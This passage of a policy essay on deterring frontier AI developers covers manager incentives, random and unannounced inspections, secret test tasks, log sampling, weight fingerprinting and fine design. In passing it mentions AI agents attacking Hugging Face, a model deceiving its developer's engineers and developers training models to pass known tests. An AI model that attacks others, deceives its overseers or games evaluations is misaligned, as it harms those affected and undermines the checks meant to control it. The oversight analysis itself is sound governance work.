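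Suppose a manager owns 0.1% of a developer and would receive a $1 million bonus for releasing a model on time. Cutting the tests short creates a 10% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, the European maximum in the earlier example. The company's expected loss is $120 million, but the manager's expected loss through the shares is only $120,000. Even a fine that would easily deter the company may therefore fail to deter the manager who makes the decision.

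Buell, a law professor at Duke University, writes that directing incentives towards managers is more important, and harder to get right, when the managers did not commit the offence themselves. At a frontier developer, an executive might set an impossible deadline, and a junior engineer might respond by skipping a test. Punishing only the engineer would leave the deadline in place, but it might be hard to prove that the executive wanted anyone to break the law.

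The company could hold back part of executives' bonuses for several years and cancel it if a serious undisclosed incident came to light. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-term profits, which supports this approach. The law could also require a named executive to sign each risk assessment. Personal penalties should depend on what the executive concealed or failed to check, because an executive who faced punishment for every incident would have a strong reason to suppress bad news.

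### Random selection from a list of five

Randomly testing 10% of 10,000 drivers saves 9,000 tests and still gives every driver a reason to stay sober, because any of them could be picked. Random selection saves far fewer tests when there are only five developers. If an authority picked one of the five at random each year, it would save four inspections, but each developer would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without one, and developers release new models far more often than every five years. With so few inspections to save, the authority could test all five.

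Keeping inspection dates secret would still be useful. If a developer relaxes its monitoring for three months each year before a big release, a visit on a known date will never catch it. One visit on a random date has a 25% chance of catching it, and four such visits have a 68% chance between them.

Inspectors can also keep the content of a test secret. Suppose a test suite contains 100 tasks, and a developer has trained its model to behave well on 90 of them. If the inspectors draw 20 tasks at random, there is about a 90% chance that the developer has not trained the model for at least one of them.

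Random sampling can greatly reduce the work of inspecting a company. If a developer's agents complete a million tasks in a year and seriously breach the rules in 1,000 of them, an inspector who reads 3,000 randomly chosen logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If the inspector recognises only half the breaches, the chance is still 78%. Sampling works only if the developer keeps complete records and the inspector chooses the sample.

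Companies already use random selection in this way. Arlen and Kraakman's examples of policing by companies include an airline that randomly tests its pilots. The method suits large numbers of people or events, and although there are few frontier developers, each has plenty of both.

There are too few AI developers for an authority to rely on statistics when adjusting its inspections. The American trucking regulator raised its random drug-testing rate from 25% to 50% in 2020, after the share of positive tests reached 1%. Among five developers, a single offender raises the share of offenders from zero to 20%, which is weak evidence that the industry's behaviour is changing. The authority would do better to investigate the cause of each failure.

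### Reports without names

There are so few AI developers that readers can easily trace an anonymous report to its author. Suppose a report gives three details, each of which fits half the possible authors. About 1,250 of 10,000 drivers would fit all three, but probably only one of five developers would.

This makes anonymised incident-sharing less attractive to developers. An authority could remove more details, but other companies would then learn less from the report. It would do better to accept that rivals will work out who wrote the report, and to restrict how they can use it, for instance by banning them from quoting it in advertising. When the details are especially revealing, the authority could instead publish a test for the same fault for developers to run on their own models.

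One advantage of having few firms is that an authority would need fewer penalty cases to deter them. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, most companies could not identify the prominent penalty case in their industry. If an authority publicly fined one of five frontier developers, however, the other four would certainly hear about it.

### Control over the test, the rules and the location

An athlete gives a sample under a tester's supervision, but a frontier developer usually supplies both the model and the computers that run it. Testing whatever the developer submits is therefore a weak form of enforcement.

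Inspectors could check whether the model in use has the same weights as the tested one by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes that change if any of the weights do. Matching fingerprints would not show that the two had the same tools or instructions, so inspectors would also need access to the developer's systems. If a developer refused access during an unannounced check, the authority could treat the refusal itself as a breach, much as anti-doping officials treat missed tests.

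A driver has little influence over the rules on drug testing, while a frontier developer can lobby for a narrower definition or a smaller fine. A law that sets fines as a share of turnover, as the EU's does, at least keeps them in proportion as companies grow. Legislators could also ask experts without ties to developers to choose the test methods, and could publish companies' requests for changes.

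Developers can also move some of their work abroad, which weakens a duty that applies only to models trained in a particular place. The EU regulates any company that supplies a general-purpose model to its market, wherever the model was trained, so a developer can avoid the rules only by giving up its European customers. But the rules may never apply to a model trained and used only abroad, even if it could do serious harm in Europe. Governments would need agreements to inspect such models or share reports about them.

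### Fines that nobody will collect

Arlen and Kraakman's formula can produce a fine that no company could pay. If a disaster caused $500 billion of damage and the authorities had an 80% chance of tracing it to the developer, the fine would have to be $625 billion. A developer that would go bankrupt at $100 billion has no reason to fear a fine larger than that. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that when a company could become insolvent, it may be better to penalise it for neglecting a specific duty than to wait until it causes harm.

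In the earlier example, delaying a model for another month of tests would cost Elm $300 million and reduce its expected liability by only $100 million. A fine of just over $200 million for skipping the tests would change Elm's decision if the authority were certain to notice. Elm could pay that fine, but it could never pay for the disaster. The authority would still have to know which tests were worth a month's delay.

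A government may also be unwilling to impose a penalty, even one that a developer could pay. If it suspends one truck driver out of 10,000, other drivers can take over the route. If it shuts down one of five frontier developers, it may disrupt hospitals, banks and its own departments, and help foreign rivals. The Commerce Department, for example, soon lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5.

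Developers will discount a threat they expect the government to abandon. A $10 billion fine with a 1% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $100 million, compared with $400 million for a $500 million fine with an 80% chance, so the smaller fine is the stronger deterrent. Rules that rely on one drastic punishment, such as withdrawing a company's right to operate, are weaker for this reason. A series of smaller penalties would be more believable, especially if the law made them automatic. They could start with daily fines for missing records, followed by a ban on using one unsafe model that left customers with access to the company's older ones.

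### Where the comparison holds

The Danish tax results probably apply well to companies, because a company also finds it harder to hide what an outsider can report, as Hugging Face did after the attack by OpenAI's agents. Businesses that rent out computing power could report how much each developer used, which would help an authority check which models exceeded the legal threshold. A developer that owned its data centres could avoid this check, so the authority would need another source, such as the companies that sold that developer its chips.

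Third parties know less about AI incidents than employers know about wages. An employer sends the tax office the same figure that the worker should put on their tax return. A computing supplier can see that a model ran for a month, but not whether it deceived the developer's engineers. For incidents inside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent to the employer is an evaluator or staff member who can report to the authority without the developer's permission.

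Managers and engineers also act on ordinary human motives at work. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, draw on psychological evidence that people care about others, make most decisions intuitively and respond to the social condemnation a law expresses as well as to its penalties. An engineer may therefore report a dangerous model because staying silent seems wrong, even if silence would save the company money. In one experiment listed by Charness and Sutter, two people had to agree on how much to give a stranger, and the more generous of the two had more influence over the decision. One concerned member of a release committee might change its mind in the same way, provided the company lets that person take part.

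The evidence on companies favours combining several measures. *What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on deterring corporate crime, pooled studies of new laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory policies. The benefits were most consistent where authorities used several of these together, while the results for single measures were weaker or more mixed. The review can't show which combination would suit frontier AI, since the companies studied were mostly in older industries and authorities combined different measures in different places. But it makes it less likely that one measure borrowed from the policing of individuals, such as a random test or a larger fine, would be enough by itself.
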